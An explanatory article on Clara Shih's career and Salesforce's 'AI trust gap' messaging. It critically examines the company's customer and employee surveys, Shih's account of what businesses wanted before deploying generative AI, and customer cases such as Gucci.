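# Clara Shih on the "AI trust gap" and customer trust in generative AI

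## Who Clara Shih is and what the "AI trust gap" means

Clara Shih is an American technology executive who ran the AI business of Salesforce, a large maker of business software, from May 2023 until November 2024. Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, was then new to most companies. Shih told business audiences that companies were eager to use it but did not yet trust it, and that their customers trusted the companies even less. Salesforce called this problem the "AI trust gap".

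People at Salesforce used "AI trust gap" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Shih's career

Shih first joined Salesforce in 2006, where, according to a 2023 profile in TIME, she led the team building its app platform. She left in 2009 and co-founded Hearsay Systems, whose software helps financial advisers and insurance agents use social media without breaking industry rules.

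Hearsay at first signed up anyone who sold through long personal relationships, including estate agents and Avon sellers, for $50 a month, Shih recalled on AppDirect's podcast *Decoding Social Business*. Then agents at one big insurer began recommending it to each other. Once dozens of them were paying for it, the insurer's head office told Hearsay to stop, because regulations govern what people who sell financial products may write to clients. Shih and her co-founder nearly walked away. But a friend with a law degree helped them read the regulations, and they decided that software could meet their requirements and made regulated firms their market. By the time of the podcast, more than 170,000 advisers and agents used the product.

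Shih's later argument about AI is similar. A firm forbids a useful tool because of what might go wrong, and the seller then offers controls that let the firm allow it.

The podcast seems to date from late 2020, since Shih had just moved from chief executive of Hearsay to chair and her examples include congratulating a client on the Dodgers' win. She described each contact with a customer as "a deposit in a reservoir of trust". In her view, an adviser builds trust by explaining a new tax law or congratulating a client on a new job. A sales pitch draws on that trust, and a seller who has built none has not earned the right to ask for a call. Shih thought that people were losing trust in institutions, including banks, while their trust in their own adviser had never been higher. She mentioned studies with financial firms in which clients were 40 times as likely to open and act on an article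 if it came from their adviser rather than the company. She gave no details, and Hearsay sold the tools for sending such articles, so the number is best taken as an illustration.

Shih was already complaining that the machine learning behind consumer platforms had become hard to understand, and that the platforms had tuned it for clicks with no checks and balances. She also expected algorithms to take over much of an adviser's routine work, such as building portfolios, leaving more time for the relationship with the client.

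Sources differ on when Shih returned to Salesforce. TIME and HubSpot's board biography, *Clara Shih*, give 2020, while Cordova (2024), in *AI Industry Accelerators*, gives 2021. On the podcast she was still wondering what to do next, so around the end of 2020 is a fair guess. She ran Service Cloud, the company's software for customer service departments, and became chief executive of Salesforce AI in May 2023. Cordova writes that Shih worked in that job on the Einstein Trust Layer, a set of checks between a company's data and a language model. Cordova also quotes her telling the *New York Times* that she felt "a tremendous sense of personal responsibility toward creating AI that is trusted".

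In November 2024 Shih left Salesforce to head a new business AI group at Meta. Martin, in *Salesforce AI CEO Joins Meta*, called the move a surprise, since she had been on stage two months earlier promoting Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Her group at Meta built agents that answer customers' messages for businesses on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

She no longer runs that group. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Chief Revenue Officer Exits in Broad Leadership Reshuffle* (2025) reported in November that she was stepping back after her father's unexpected death. Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, an interview with the journalist Casey Newton, puts her departure in the spring of 2026. She may have given up the group first and the job later. By April 2026 she was an adviser to Meta, according to Angelo's *You feel radicalized* (2026). Shih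 has sat on HubSpot's board since November 2025, but the HubSpot biography is out of date and still lists her as head of the group.

Shih's main work as of December 2026 is the New Work Foundation, a nonprofit that helps young people find jobs and learn to use AI. She founded it with Nick Mehta, a former software chief executive. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provide part of its funding, according to *The most powerful models sit behind subscriptions many young people can’t afford* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

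Shih has also revised one of her earlier beliefs. In 2023 she told TIME that AI would take some of the load off workers, not replace them. Newton later asked her about Agentforce, which Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had credited with letting the company reduce its customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. Shih answered that she had believed such products would free support workers to solve harder problems and build relationships, and that this had been a little true but "primarily not been true". Her answer concerns jobs and doesn't contradict her argument about trust, but it does affect the reservoir idea, which assumed that the workers who build relationships would still be there.

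### What Salesforce sells, and what companies feared in 2023

Salesforce's main product is customer relationship management (CRM) software. Companies use it to keep records of their customers (who they are, what they bought, what they complained about) and to manage the sales, service and marketing work that depends on those records. TIME reported in 2023 that Salesforce had 150,000 corporate customers.

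Those companies keep their records on computers they do not own. Shih told TIME that this had seemed "kind of a crazy idea" until Salesforce persuaded businesses that it could be done securely, and she presented generative AI as the next step. So Salesforce had long experience of selling a technology by addressing worries about data.

A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes text in response to a prompt, which is the question or instruction a user gives it. It builds an answer piece by piece, choosing what is likely to come next given everything so far. Nothing in that basic process checks the answer against a company's records, so the answer can be fluent but wrong. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Hallucinations are a danger for a company that wants to answer customers' questions automatically, because the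 customer has no way of telling a correct refund policy from an invented one.

The other fear was about leaks, because these systems often need private information to be useful. Patrick Stokes of Salesforce demonstrated the problem at a company event in mid-2023, and Salesforce published a recording. In his example, an investment manager asks a language model to write to a client called Lauren about the firm's services. The first draft is "entirely unusable", Stokes says, because the model has no information about the firm or Lauren. He then adds who the manager is, what the business does, and that Lauren has been a customer for seven years. The email gets much better, but producing it means sending Lauren's personal details to the model.

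This worried companies more than putting the same details in a database did. Stokes pointed out that a fact in a database or spreadsheet has a location, so the company can let one employee see it and not another. He then asked the audience where in their brains they stored the facts about an apple. Nobody can point to the place. People have learned that apples are round, grow on trees and are red or sometimes green, and they combine those properties when they need them. What a language model has learned is spread through it in a similar way, so there is no single field that a company can restrict.

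The comparison applies to what a model learns in training. A model learns from prompts in this way only if the company running it later trains on them. In 2023, according to TIME, OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT unless they opted out. An employee who pasted in a client list might have given it to OpenAI permanently. Even a provider that never trained on prompts might store them, which gave companies another place to worry about their data.

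### Where the phrase came from

Salesforce was already using the term "trust gap" in its presentations by the summer of 2023. At the company's event for banks, insurers and other financial firms, where Stokes gave his demonstration, another presenter (not Shih) said every leader was excited but cautious, "because there's a trust gap". The presenter explained that AI was the top priority for leaders, but their customers were less keen, and under half of customers trusted companies with their data. The next topic was Einstein, Salesforce's own AI.

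In August, Salesforce published *State of the Connected Customer*, a survey report on its clients' customers. Mazalon's article *Einstein Trust Layer*, on the trade site Salesforce Ben, used the survey to answer whether the gap existed. The article's subtitle is a question about what this "trust gap" is that Salesforce keeps talking about, which suggests that people around the company were hearing the term often.

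Benioff brought the phrase to a bigger audience in September, at the company's annual Dreamforce conference. According to ITPro's *Dreamforce 2023*, he said there appeared to be "this thing called a trust gap" and attributed it to the technology, whose makers might not have built as much trust into it as people had expected. He preferred to call hallucinations lies. He also warned that the companies behind language models wanted corporate data next, and that a business that gave them its data would never see it again. That is too strong as a general statement, since it depends on what a provider does with the prompts it receives. He said the industry needed a "trust revolution", a phrase Tao (2023) also reported in *Trust undergirds the use of data for AI*.

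The phrase "AI trust gap" is the company's, but Shih made the argument in other words. She told TIME that everyone's first thought was how to use generative AI safely. On stage in July 2024, she said that unreliable output was keeping many companies from releasing AI products widely, and that the question they faced was "Do I trust AI to drive business?" (Fortune, 2024).

Salesforce stood to gain if buyers believed in an AI trust gap, because it sold products meant to close it. The notice for O'Brien and Tauber's webcast, *Innovate Fast with AI built on a Foundation of Trust*, defines the gap as AI being the top priority for chief executives while 59% of customers do not trust companies with their data, then invites the reader to learn how to bridge it with Salesforce. TIME's profile of Shih is not an outside check on the company's case either, since Benioff owns the magazine, as the profile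 discloses. None of this makes the company's claim wrong. Plenty of companies did worry about leaks and false answers, and a vendor that hears the same worry from many buyers has a good reason to build something for it. But because Salesforce stood to gain, it had little reason to be strict about what the phrase covered.

The term's meaning became looser over time. In 2025 Salesforce used "trust gap" for a standoff inside companies between executives who favoured AI agents and employees who were sceptical of them. In another article, Salesforce used it for a gap between the technology and the people implementing it.

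### Three gaps under one name

Three uses of the phrase matter most for judging Shih's argument.

The summer event and the webcast both compared executives' eagerness for AI with customers' trust in companies with their data. The two groups answered different questions, so the difference between their answers doesn't measure a gap. The customers' question also wasn't about AI. Someone who distrusts companies with personal data because of a breach years ago, or because of ads that follow them around the internet, would have given the same answer if ChatGPT had never existed. The comparison does support a modest warning that companies were preparing to feed customer records into a new technology when many of those customers already doubted them. Showing that AI had made matters worse would require asking the same question before and after, or asking about AI itself.

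The August 2023 survey report allows a better comparison because the same customers rate both their trust in companies' honesty and their trust in companies' use of AI. If they rate companies lower on AI, that suggests a doubt about AI in particular and not just a low opinion of business. The survey still measures only attitudes, and customers may be wrong about a particular company whether they trust its use of AI or doubt it.

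Shih's July 2024 question is instead about the gap between a company's interest in AI and its own trust in what the AI produces. It involves customers only as people who might receive a wrong answer. This is mostly a question about the product, and a company can partly answer it without a survey by running the system on real cases and counting the mistakes. Benioff's remarks about lies also concern trust in what AI produces, but his warnings about corporate data concern a business's trust in its AI supplier.

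What a software vendor can promise depends on which gap the speaker means. Removing names from a prompt before it leaves a bank's systems may well satisfy the bank's security team. It will do much less for a customer who distrusts the bank itself and will probably never hear of the software. And even a bank whose customers trust it completely has a problem if its chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate.

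## What the surveys found about customers and employees

Salesforce's main evidence that customers distrusted companies' use of AI was a survey of 11,000 consumers and 3,300 business buyers (people who buy on behalf of a company) in 25 countries, run between 3 May and 14 July 2023. Salesforce called both groups "customers". The headline result, in Salesforce's *Businesses Adopting AI Risk a ‘Trust Gap’ with Customers*, was that 76% of customers trusted companies to make honest claims about their products and services, while only 57% trusted them to use AI ethically.

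Salesforce reported that 89% of customers thought it important to know whether they were communicating with AI or a human, and 80% thought it important for humans to validate what AI produces. Only 37% believed AI was as accurate as a person. When Salesforce asked what would raise their trust in AI, 57% chose seeing how companies use it, 52% chose human checks on its output and 49% chose more control over it. VentureBeat reported lower figures for outside supervision, with 39% choosing a third-party ethics review and 36% choosing government oversight.

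So many customers were uneasy about AI. It is harder to say how much less they trusted companies with AI than with other things.

### How large the gap was

The full 2023 edition of Salesforce's *State of the Connected Customer* reports whether respondents trusted companies completely, mostly, mostly not or not at all to do each of eight things. Making honest claims about products got the highest rating, at 76%, and using AI ethically got the lowest, at 57%. AI also had the largest share of respondents with no trust at all, at 10%. Among the other items, 68% trusted companies to use customer information responsibly and 63% trusted them to act in society's best interest. AI therefore rated 19 points below product claims, 11 below customer information and 6 below society's interest. Salesforce's headline used the 19-point gap, the widest between any two items.

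In its announcement, Salesforce also described a clear distinction between customers' "overall trust in companies" and their faith in companies' use of AI. But only 51% of customers in the survey said they generally trusted companies, lower than the 57% who trusted them to use AI ethically. The two questions probably had different answer choices, so the six-point difference may mean little. Still, it does not fit the idea that customers generally trust companies but distrust their use of AI.

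The "customer" figures are harder to use because they combine consumers with business buyers. Buyers were 23% of the sample and were much keener on AI. Among buyers, 73% were open to companies using AI to improve their experiences, compared with 51% of consumers. Weighting those figures by group size (0.23 × 73 + 0.77 × 51) gives the 56% that Salesforce reported for customers as a whole. Salesforce did not separate the two groups in reporting that 57% of customers trusted companies to use AI ethically. But 67% of buyers trusted companies in general, compared with 47% of consumers. If the same 20-point gap held for AI ethics, about 72% of buyers and 52% of consumers trusted companies on it. The 57% would then be slightly too high for a supermarket and much too low for a firm that sells to other firms.

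Salesforce did not define "ethically", so some respondents may have been thinking about leaked data and others about biased decisions, job losses or fake reviews. A company can't tell from the 57% which problem it would have to fix. In answer to separate questions, 75% said generative AI could bring new risks to data security, and 63% were concerned about bias. VentureBeat offered its own interpretation of trust in AI as a matter of individual rights, privacy and non-discrimination. The question also didn't name a particular company, and people often think better of firms they know. In the same survey, 62% said their favourite brands always or often made it easy to reach a person, compared with 51% for most companies. Shih had made a similar point about banks and financial advisers.

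### What changed after 2022

Salesforce also reported that the share of consumers open to the use of AI fell from 65% to 51% in a year, and the share of business buyers from 82% to 73%.

The earlier numbers come from the 2022 edition of Salesforce's *State of the Connected Customer*. Its interviews ran from December 2021 to the start of February 2022, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The report's examples of everyday AI were voice assistants and automatically generated playlists. By the summer of 2023, a question about AI would have made many people think of a chatbot that wrote essays and made things up. Some of the fall may therefore come from a change in what respondents took "AI" to mean, rather than a change in their opinion of the older tools.

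The countries surveyed changed too. Seven of the 29 countries in the 2022 survey, including all five in Latin America, were missing in 2023, and those seven had supplied about 28% of respondents. This probably doesn't explain the fall. It could account for the whole drop among consumers only if nearly everyone in the seven countries had been open to AI in 2022. So consumers very likely did become less open, though perhaps by less than 14 points.

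Customers' trust did not fall with it. The share who trusted companies to use AI ethically rose from 48% in 2020 to 57% in 2022, and was still 57% in 2023. People can lose interest in a technology for reasons unrelated to ethics. More than two-thirds of customers in the 2023 survey said they would not use a company's chatbot again after one bad experience, which seems more like a complaint about quality.

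Salesforce reported what people said they would do, but did not check whether respondents who distrusted AI bought less, refused to share data or avoided chatbots. Its other results suggest that AI was rarely the deciding factor, so a customer may sincerely dislike a retailer's use of AI and keep shopping there because it is cheap. In its 2024 survey, the most common reasons customers gave for leaving a brand were high prices (65%) and poor service (43%). When asked how a brand could earn their trust, 54% chose fair pricing, the most popular answer, and 35% chose protecting privacy and data.

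### The 2024 drop

In the next edition, Salesforce's *State of the AI Connected Customer*, trust in ethical use had fallen to 42%. Salesforce reported a 16-point fall because it now gave the 2023 figure as 58%, apparently due to rounding. If the fall was real, it was much stronger evidence for Shih's argument than anything in the 2023 survey. But Salesforce had changed the survey, and the other answers don't fit a simple loss of trust in AI.

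| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 29 | 25 | 18 |
| Business buyers' share of the sample | 23% | 23% | 9% |
| Trust companies to use AI ethically | 57% | 57% | 42% |
| Concerned about unethical use of AI | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Important to know if it is AI | – | 89% | 72% |
| Important for a human to validate output | – | 80% | 71% |
| AI makes trustworthiness more important | – | 68% | 61% |

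The smaller share of business buyers explains only a little of the fall. If buyers' trust were 20 percentage points higher than consumers', cutting buyers' share from 23% to 9% would lower the combined figure by about three points.

In the rest of the table, concern about unethical use barely changed, although the share of customers who felt it strongly rose from 22% in 2020 to 37% in 2024. Demand for disclosure and human checks fell, though the disclosure question had changed slightly, from AI in general to an "AI agent", meaning a system that carries out tasks in several steps. This is puzzling because concern and demand should both have risen if customers had lost that much faith in companies' ethics. Respondents in 2024 seem to have been less willing to agree with statements of many kinds.

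The trust figure may have fallen partly because the answer options changed. The 2023 trust question had no middle option. Several 2024 questions did, and about a third of respondents chose "neutral" when asked about AI agents. Salesforce did not publish the options for the 2024 question on ethical use, but a new middle option would have lowered the trust figure even if nobody had changed their mind. Weighting may also have contributed. YouGov weighted the answers to the 2024 consumer survey, described in Salesforce's *New Research Shows How AI Agents Can Step In*, to represent adults in each country, but Salesforce mentioned no weighting in 2023.

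Other results also changed more than opinions usually do in a year. The share of customers who felt that companies treated them as unique individuals rose from 39% to 73%. Yet 71% said they trusted companies less than a year earlier, though answers to that question had split about evenly for several years before. Companies are unlikely to have become so much more personal and so much less trustworthy at the same time. Trust plausibly fell somewhat between 2023 and 2024, but 16 points is not a reliable estimate of the drop.

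Salesforce thought the general decline was partly due to inflation and data breaches, which have little to do with AI. In a Newsweek opinion piece, *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution*, the consultant Josh Leibner similarly argues that AI is making an older loss of trust worse. He cites the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 70% of people across 28 countries were hesitant or unwilling to trust someone whose values, sources of facts, approach to problems or background differed from theirs. That question was not about AI, but the result suggests that companies would face considerable distrust even without AI.

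In the 2024 survey, 40% of customers were comfortable with an AI agent scheduling appointments for them, but only 17% with one making financial decisions for them. Business buyers were again more open to AI, with 46% willing to work with an AI agent instead of a person to get faster service, compared with 30% of consumers. These answers are a better guide than an overall trust score for a company choosing where to start with AI.

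Salesforce was still offering the 2024 edition on its website in June 2026, so its series does not show whether customers' trust has recovered. Companies' use of AI grew in the meantime. In a 2026 survey of 3,075 customer service professionals, Salesforce found that AI agents had moved from pilot programmes to mainstream deployment, and that customer satisfaction had improved more than any other measure. These respondents may see satisfaction scores, but they can't speak for customers' trust. Salesforce's evidence indicates that companies went ahead with AI without first winning customers over, although a lack of customer trust may have slowed them.

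### What employees said

Shih's argument also concerned trust inside companies, and Salesforce surveyed employees several times. Salesforce's *61% of Workers Embrace Generative AI* (2023) reported in June that 61% of more than 4,000 full-time employees used generative AI at work or planned to, and that 73% thought it brought new security risks. Nearly 60% of those who planned to use it did not know how to do so with trusted data sources or while keeping sensitive data secure. Most of this group had not started using it, so it isn't surprising that many still had to learn. CIO Dive, covering what appears to be the same survey, described the respondents as sales, service, marketing and commerce staff in the United States, Britain and Australia. These are knowledge workers in jobs for which Salesforce sells software, so they don't represent employees in general.

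In a larger survey, conducted online from 18 to 31 October 2023, YouGov questioned more than 14,000 full-time employees in 14 countries. Salesforce's *More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work* reported that 28% of workers were using generative AI at work, over half of them without their employer's formal approval. The more exact figures that circulated were 55% for unapproved tools and 40% for banned tools.

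The 55% and 40% are both percentages of generative AI users, which several outlets got wrong. TechRadar's *Many workers are using AI in the office without approval* applied the 55% to all workers. Futurum Group's *More Than 50% of Workers Admit to Using Unapproved Generative AI Tools* did the same, though it gave the right base for the 40%. Since 28% of employees were users, about 15% of all employees had used an unapproved tool, as the headline of Mind's *Nearly 15% of employees use generative AI at work* reflects. By the same arithmetic, about 11% had used a banned tool, which is enough to worry a security team but far from most of the workforce.

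Salesforce's announcement does not include YouGov's exact questions. Futurum writes that workers "have used" such tools, which would count both someone who tried ChatGPT once and someone who pasted in client records every day. "Unapproved" is also broad, since 39% of workers in the same survey said their employer held no strong opinion on generative AI, and an employee at such a firm could hardly have had formal approval. The 40% figure for banned tools is better evidence that people were breaking rules, because an employer has to decide to ban a tool.

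These answers also show how much people's behaviour can differ from their attitudes. Many users agreed that safe and ethical use meant using only company-approved programs, and many used other programs anyway. If employees do this when their jobs may be at risk, customers' stated worries about AI are a weak guide to whether they will use a chatbot.

The training figure has a different base because it covers all workers, whether or not they used AI. Nearly seven in ten had never received or completed training in using generative AI safely and ethically at work. About 40% of the sample neither used generative AI nor expected to use it soon, so employers had less reason to train them. Salesforce did not give the share of users without training, which would matter most.

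There is less evidence that workers distrusted the data used to train AI. Salesforce said in its introduction to an interview with its chief legal officer, Sabastian Niles, that a recent study had found that more than half of workers did not trust this data, but it did not give the study's sample, date or survey question. Salesforce's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Global C-Suite Execs Say Trust in AI Drives Business* (2024) may describe the same study. It also compared workers who trusted the data with those who didn't. Of those who distrusted it, 75% thought AI lacked the information it needed to be useful, while 51% of all workers said this of generative AI.

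Salesforce concluded that better data builds trust and so gets more people to use AI. Workers may also have tried a tool, got poor answers and blamed the data. Few employees can have known what a model was trained on, so those who said they distrusted the data may have meant that it was out of date, that someone had taken it without permission, or that they didn't believe the answers.

### Which figures Shih used

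Shih herself cited few of these numbers. The clearest example is from an interview on Salesforce's website soon after she took over Salesforce AI in 2023. She said, without naming a survey, that 41% of business leaders did not understand their data because it was too complex and they were overwhelmed by it. The figure doesn't measure customers' trust or leaders' trust in AI. Shih used it to argue that managing data was the most important thing a business could do to make generative AI work, and then recommended Data Cloud, Salesforce's product for bringing a company's data together.

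Salesforce put other figures next to comments from Shih that did not mention them. The main example is its announcement of the report *Trends in AI for CRM*, where Salesforce listed the 55%, the 40% and the 69% without training. It said of the first two only that "many" employees were using such tools, and did not mention that they were percentages of users. Shih's comment was about what companies needed besides a language model, such as access controls, data masking (hiding personal details before the model sees them) and audit trails.

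The same announcement changed how two of the customer figures were described. It said that 74% "of the general population" was concerned about unethical use of AI. This appears to be the 2023 result for customers, nearly a quarter of whom were answering as business buyers. It also said that 56% were open to AI when companies focused on giving users control. In the 2023 survey, 56% were open to AI for better experiences, with no such condition. The added condition makes the figure look like support for giving users control.

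ITPro's *AI, hallucinations and Foo Fighters at Dreamforce 2023* reported the 76% and 57% figures as Salesforce's internal research, placing them between a summary of Shih's views and a quotation from her remarks at the conference. It said 76% of customers trusted companies to make honest claims about AI products, but the survey had asked about a company's products and services in general. ITPro's version would be odd evidence for a trust gap, since it implies that most customers already believed what companies told them about AI. In the quotation, Shih cited no statistics and described what Salesforce's own customers, the companies that buy its software, kept asking her.

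## What Shih said companies wanted before they would deploy AI

Shih's own evidence for the trust gap came mainly from meetings with companies that used Salesforce or were thinking of buying its AI. In interviews from 2023 and 2024, she said these companies asked first about trust, then about business results, and then about how to help their staff adapt.

### From leaks to business results

In her 2023 interview with Salesforce, Shih said almost every company she met was worried about leaking sensitive data. Many chief information officers had stopped employees from using ChatGPT. Her priorities for the job were, in order, to make generative AI safe, make it worth paying for, and use it to change how companies work.

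Shih added two more worries in her Dreamforce keynote that September, which Salesforce released as *The AI + Data Copilot Revolution feat. Gucci and SiriusXM*. A company can't simply train a model on all its data, because its employees have different rights to see that data. And language models learn from the internet, which contains plenty of bias and hate speech.

In CXOTalk's *Practical AI for the Enterprise* (February 2024), Shih called trust the "number one question" at every company she met, in regulated industries and elsewhere. The host, Michael Krigsman, found this counterintuitive because he would have expected companies to care most about what AI could do. Shih explained that with blockchain and the metaverse, people had first asked what the technology was for. With generative AI, they had already tried ChatGPT or Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and could see that it was powerful,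 so they asked first how to deploy it safely and then where to start.

That may explain why nobody asked whether AI could write a decent email, but it doesn't explain why companies would already know that AI was useful to them. Later in the same interview, Shih described companies whose boards had told them to get an AI plan. They bought a corporate version of a chatbot and then wondered what to do with it. Adoption was "very spotty" and the results weren't very good.

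The companies Shih heard from were also an unusual group, because companies that meet an AI supplier have usually decided already that AI might be worth buying. Asking about security is a normal part of buying software, and Salesforce may sometimes have raised the subject itself. At Dreamforce, Shih told Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, that "we always start by talking about trust". Her account is good evidence that buyers wanted answers about their data, but weaker evidence that this was their biggest concern.

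Shih described the order of companies' concerns most fully in a 2024 McKinsey podcast interview, *Approaching generative AI with a beginner's mindset*. Companies first wanted to know where their data would be stored, whether the model would learn from it, whether it could leak, and whether the AI would follow internal rules about who may see what. Once they were comfortable, they asked about results, such as faster customer support or a higher share of enquiries ending in a sale, because the costs of generative AI "add up". The last topic was how to get leaders and employees to work differently, which Shih thought was harder than the technology. At the end, McKinsey discloses its long-standing alliance with Salesforce, and its interviewer did not press her on any of these points.

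In July 2024, Shih said that a company might settle its worries about data and still ask whether it could trust AI to produce a business result, according to the transcript of Fortune's *Brainstorm Tech 2024* (2024). She said she had seen many companies struggle with this second question. Goldman (2024), in *Salesforce’s AI chief says the company uses its Einstein products internally*, credited her with the remark about unreliable output, but in the transcript the interviewer, Jeremy Kahn, makes that point.

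The distinction is useful because a company can inspect a supplier's contract and security controls before sending any data, but can judge results only by running the system. It also weakens Shih's February claim that trust comes before the business case. By July she was treating confidence in the business result as a kind of trust, and if "trust" includes believing that the product will work, it will nearly always come first.

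Shih also said "trust is contextual", meaning it depends on the task. A sales manager might trust AI to suggest which customers to call this quarter without trusting it to answer customers' questions. She thought trust was easier to earn for specific jobs than for a system meant to do everything. She said Salesforce also had records of which past sales and campaigns had worked, and that a model could use those as examples.

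This is probably the most useful part of her argument, and it fits the survey finding that customers were more comfortable with AI booking appointments than making financial decisions. But a narrow task can still be risky, since a chatbot that handles only refunds can make up a policy.

An audience member from Barclays then asked how Salesforce would extend its controls as AI drew on data from outside Salesforce's systems. Shih described Data Cloud but did not say how the controls would apply to outside data.

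### Four risks and the case for regulation

Shih told McKinsey that she thought of AI's risks as "four Ds". The first, data privacy and security, covers consumers' personal details and companies' secrets. The second, disinformation, particularly worried her because a US election was coming. The third, discrimination, can arise because models learn from racist and sexist material online. She saw the fourth, job displacement, as a longer-term concern. She expected AI to transform most jobs and create some new ones, as the internet had.

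Only some of these risks affect whether a company should trust a product. A company choosing a customer service tool can ask where its data goes and test whether the tool treats some groups of customers worse than others, but it can do little about fake election videos. Job losses may increase as trust grows, since a company that trusts an AI agent can give the agent more of its employees' work. Hallucinations are not one of the Ds, though Shih did mention inaccurate information when the interviewer asked about trust.

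In October 2024, Shih said in Capgemini Research Institute's *A Platform for Generative AI* that the power of generative AI "justifies strict regulation". She thought the best approach was to extend existing laws. Her example was the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a US law that requires companies to get people's consent before robocalling or texting them. Regulators had recently extended it to AI-generated voices.

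Extending a law like this is quick, and companies already know how to comply with it, but it helps less when no existing law covers the harm. Shih seems to have accepted that some new rules were needed, because she also mentioned that Salesforce had joined a coalition supporting a bill to ban ads that use AI to depict federal candidates deceptively to influence an election. Neither example would have much effect on a tool that drafts replies for service staff, so we can't tell from them how strictly she wanted governments to regulate Salesforce's own products.

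### Starting small while the data project runs

Shih wanted companies to start using AI before they trusted it completely. She told CXOTalk that banning it at work was "probably not smart" because it would make a company less competitive. She said a chief executive's job in the 1990s had been to give employees secure internet access, not to block it. She wanted companies to give employees secure access to AI too, with room to experiment, because the people closest to the work might find uses their bosses had missed.

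In 2023 she had sounded more sympathetic to the executives who blocked ChatGPT, saying it was important that they wanted to balance value and risk. The two positions are compatible if a ban lasts only until the company can offer a secure alternative, which Salesforce was selling. Bans also did not stop everyone, since some workers in Salesforce's survey admitted to using forbidden tools.

Shih gave similar advice about data. Bringing a company's records together takes months, she said, and companies should start as soon as possible but shouldn't wait until they finish to use AI. They could begin with customer service, where a model drafts a reply from the company's help articles before an employee takes the case. Employees would try to stump the model with difficult questions. If it did well, the company could adapt the replies to its own style and then try other uses. Later, the company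 could connect data from the rest of the business and let the AI take actions in other software.

This is a sensible way to limit the damage from early mistakes. It is also a sales plan, since the later steps called for more Salesforce products, including Data Cloud and MuleSoft, which connects other software. In the Capgemini Research Institute interview, Shih described a similar progression on a larger scale. Companies would first help employees work faster, then reshape whole departments, and eventually change their prices and business models.

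The claim that trust must come before broad deployment is best read as applying to each step. A company needs enough trust to try one use, and if that goes well it has a reason to try another, so trust is partly a result of deployment.

That is more plausible than a simple rule that trust comes first, but it is hard to test, because an observer can always say that a company that expanded its use of AI had enough trust and one that stopped had too little. Shih said in February 2024 that many companies were trying Salesforce's generative AI, fewer had rolled out a first use, and fewer still had several. A lack of trust could explain this, but so could high costs, disorganised data or poor answers, all of which Shih mentioned in her interviews. A comparison of how fast similar companies expanded with and without strong safeguards would be more convincing, but she didn't offer one.

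### Gucci and the other customer cases

Shih's favourite example was Gucci. Vasilis Dimitrakopoulos, its global head of client service, met her in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, to discuss how AI could help advisers write in the brand's tone of voice. A Salesforce team spent two weeks at a Gucci service centre, updating a prototype each day based on the staff's feedback. Shih thought this had helped win the staff's trust.

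On CXOTalk, Shih described how the advisers' jobs had changed. A client might call about a broken suitcase handle. The adviser would sort that out, notice a handbag in the client's online shopping cart, and talk about how Gucci made it.

At Dreamforce, Dimitrakopoulos said that Gucci had compared conversations in which advisers used the AI with conversations in which they didn't, and that a larger share led to a sale when advisers used it. When the trial ended, advisers said they missed the tool. The comparison is stronger evidence than most vendors' success stories, but he gave no figures and did not say who decided when to use the tool. If the advisers decided, they may have used it with clients who were already likely to buy, or the best advisers may have used it most.

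The trial also tested a writing assistant, whose suggestions advisers copied and pasted into their conversations. By October 2024 Shih was describing Gucci's staff as users of Agentforce. Even if they had moved to the newer product, the earlier result is weak evidence of how well an AI agent would do if it answered clients on its own. It also doesn't show whether clients trusted Gucci more. Some may have enjoyed hearing about the handbag, while others may have wondered why the person fixing their suitcase could see their shopping cart, and Shih herself had earlier described sales pitches as using up trust.

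Her other figures were mostly about time. She told McKinsey that suggested replies cut the average time to resolve a support case by 10 to 20% at companies across industries and countries. She didn't say how many companies or how they measured it. At the Fortune event she gave a figure of 15% for an unnamed global apparel retailer, whose support staff had become "brand storytellers". She had used the same phrase about Gucci, so the retailer may well be Gucci. It had also turned to AI when it was short of staff during the pandemic, so its service might have got faster anyway once hiring recovered.

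A saving of 10 to 20% is believable, but it would not free up much time. On CXOTalk, Shih had talked about service staff going from 40 minutes per case to ten. With a 10 to 20% saving, a 40-minute case would still take 32 to 36 minutes, which alone seems unlikely to turn a support department into a sales team.

The largest figure came from Simplyhealth, a British health insurer. Shih told the Capgemini Research Institute that the company had saved 90% of the time by using generative AI to respond to customers' emails, and had resolved over a third of its cases with conversational AI. She did not explain what the 90% was a percentage of. If it covers only writing the email, and writing takes half the time spent on a case, the overall saving is 45%, minus the time spent checking the draft. To judge the second figure, we would need to know how many of those cases an older chatbot or a help page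 would have resolved, and whether "resolved" included customers who gave up.

Shih also gave Salesforce itself as an example, saying AI had saved its employees more than 50,000 hours. Salesforce had roughly 70,000 employees, so the average saving was less than an hour per employee.

None of these figures came with published data or an outside check. Sellers tend to talk about their happiest customers, so such cases can show that a use is possible but not how often it works. The only hints of trouble were the Gucci technology chief's remark that the company had made some mistakes and Shih's description of Salesforce's own experience as "bumpy at times". Shih's 2026 admission to Platformer is more informative. If freeing support staff for better work has mostly not happened, Gucci was an exception, though she had presented it as a preview of what other companies could expect.

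### What changed at Meta

At Meta, Shih talked less about reassuring cautious companies and more about getting AI to small ones. In a March 2025 CNBC interview, published by NBC San Diego as *Meta is targeting ‘hundreds of millions' of businesses in agentic AI deployment*, she said that a coffee shop or an online jeweller couldn't afford a big AI team. She expected every business to have an AI agent soon, just as businesses have websites and email addresses.

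She still discussed trust when it came up. Learn Prompting's *Meta's Vision for Business AI and AI Agents*, which seems to summarise the same interview, reports that she acknowledged worries about misinformation and bias. She pointed to Llama Guard, a set of free tools from Meta that help developers catch biased, sensitive or incorrect material. She also compared doubts about AI to people's early reluctance to shop online. The comparison suggests that trust can follow use, since people got over that reluctance partly by shopping online.

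In October 2025, Shih pitched Meta's Business AI agent mainly on sales, simplicity and low cost (Retail TouchPoints, *Meta Debuts Customizable AI Agent to Help Brands Close the Sale*, 2025). But the product also applied her idea that trust depends on the task. A business could choose which topics the agent handled in WhatsApp and Messenger, and the agent could pass harder requests to other companies' support software, including Salesforce's.

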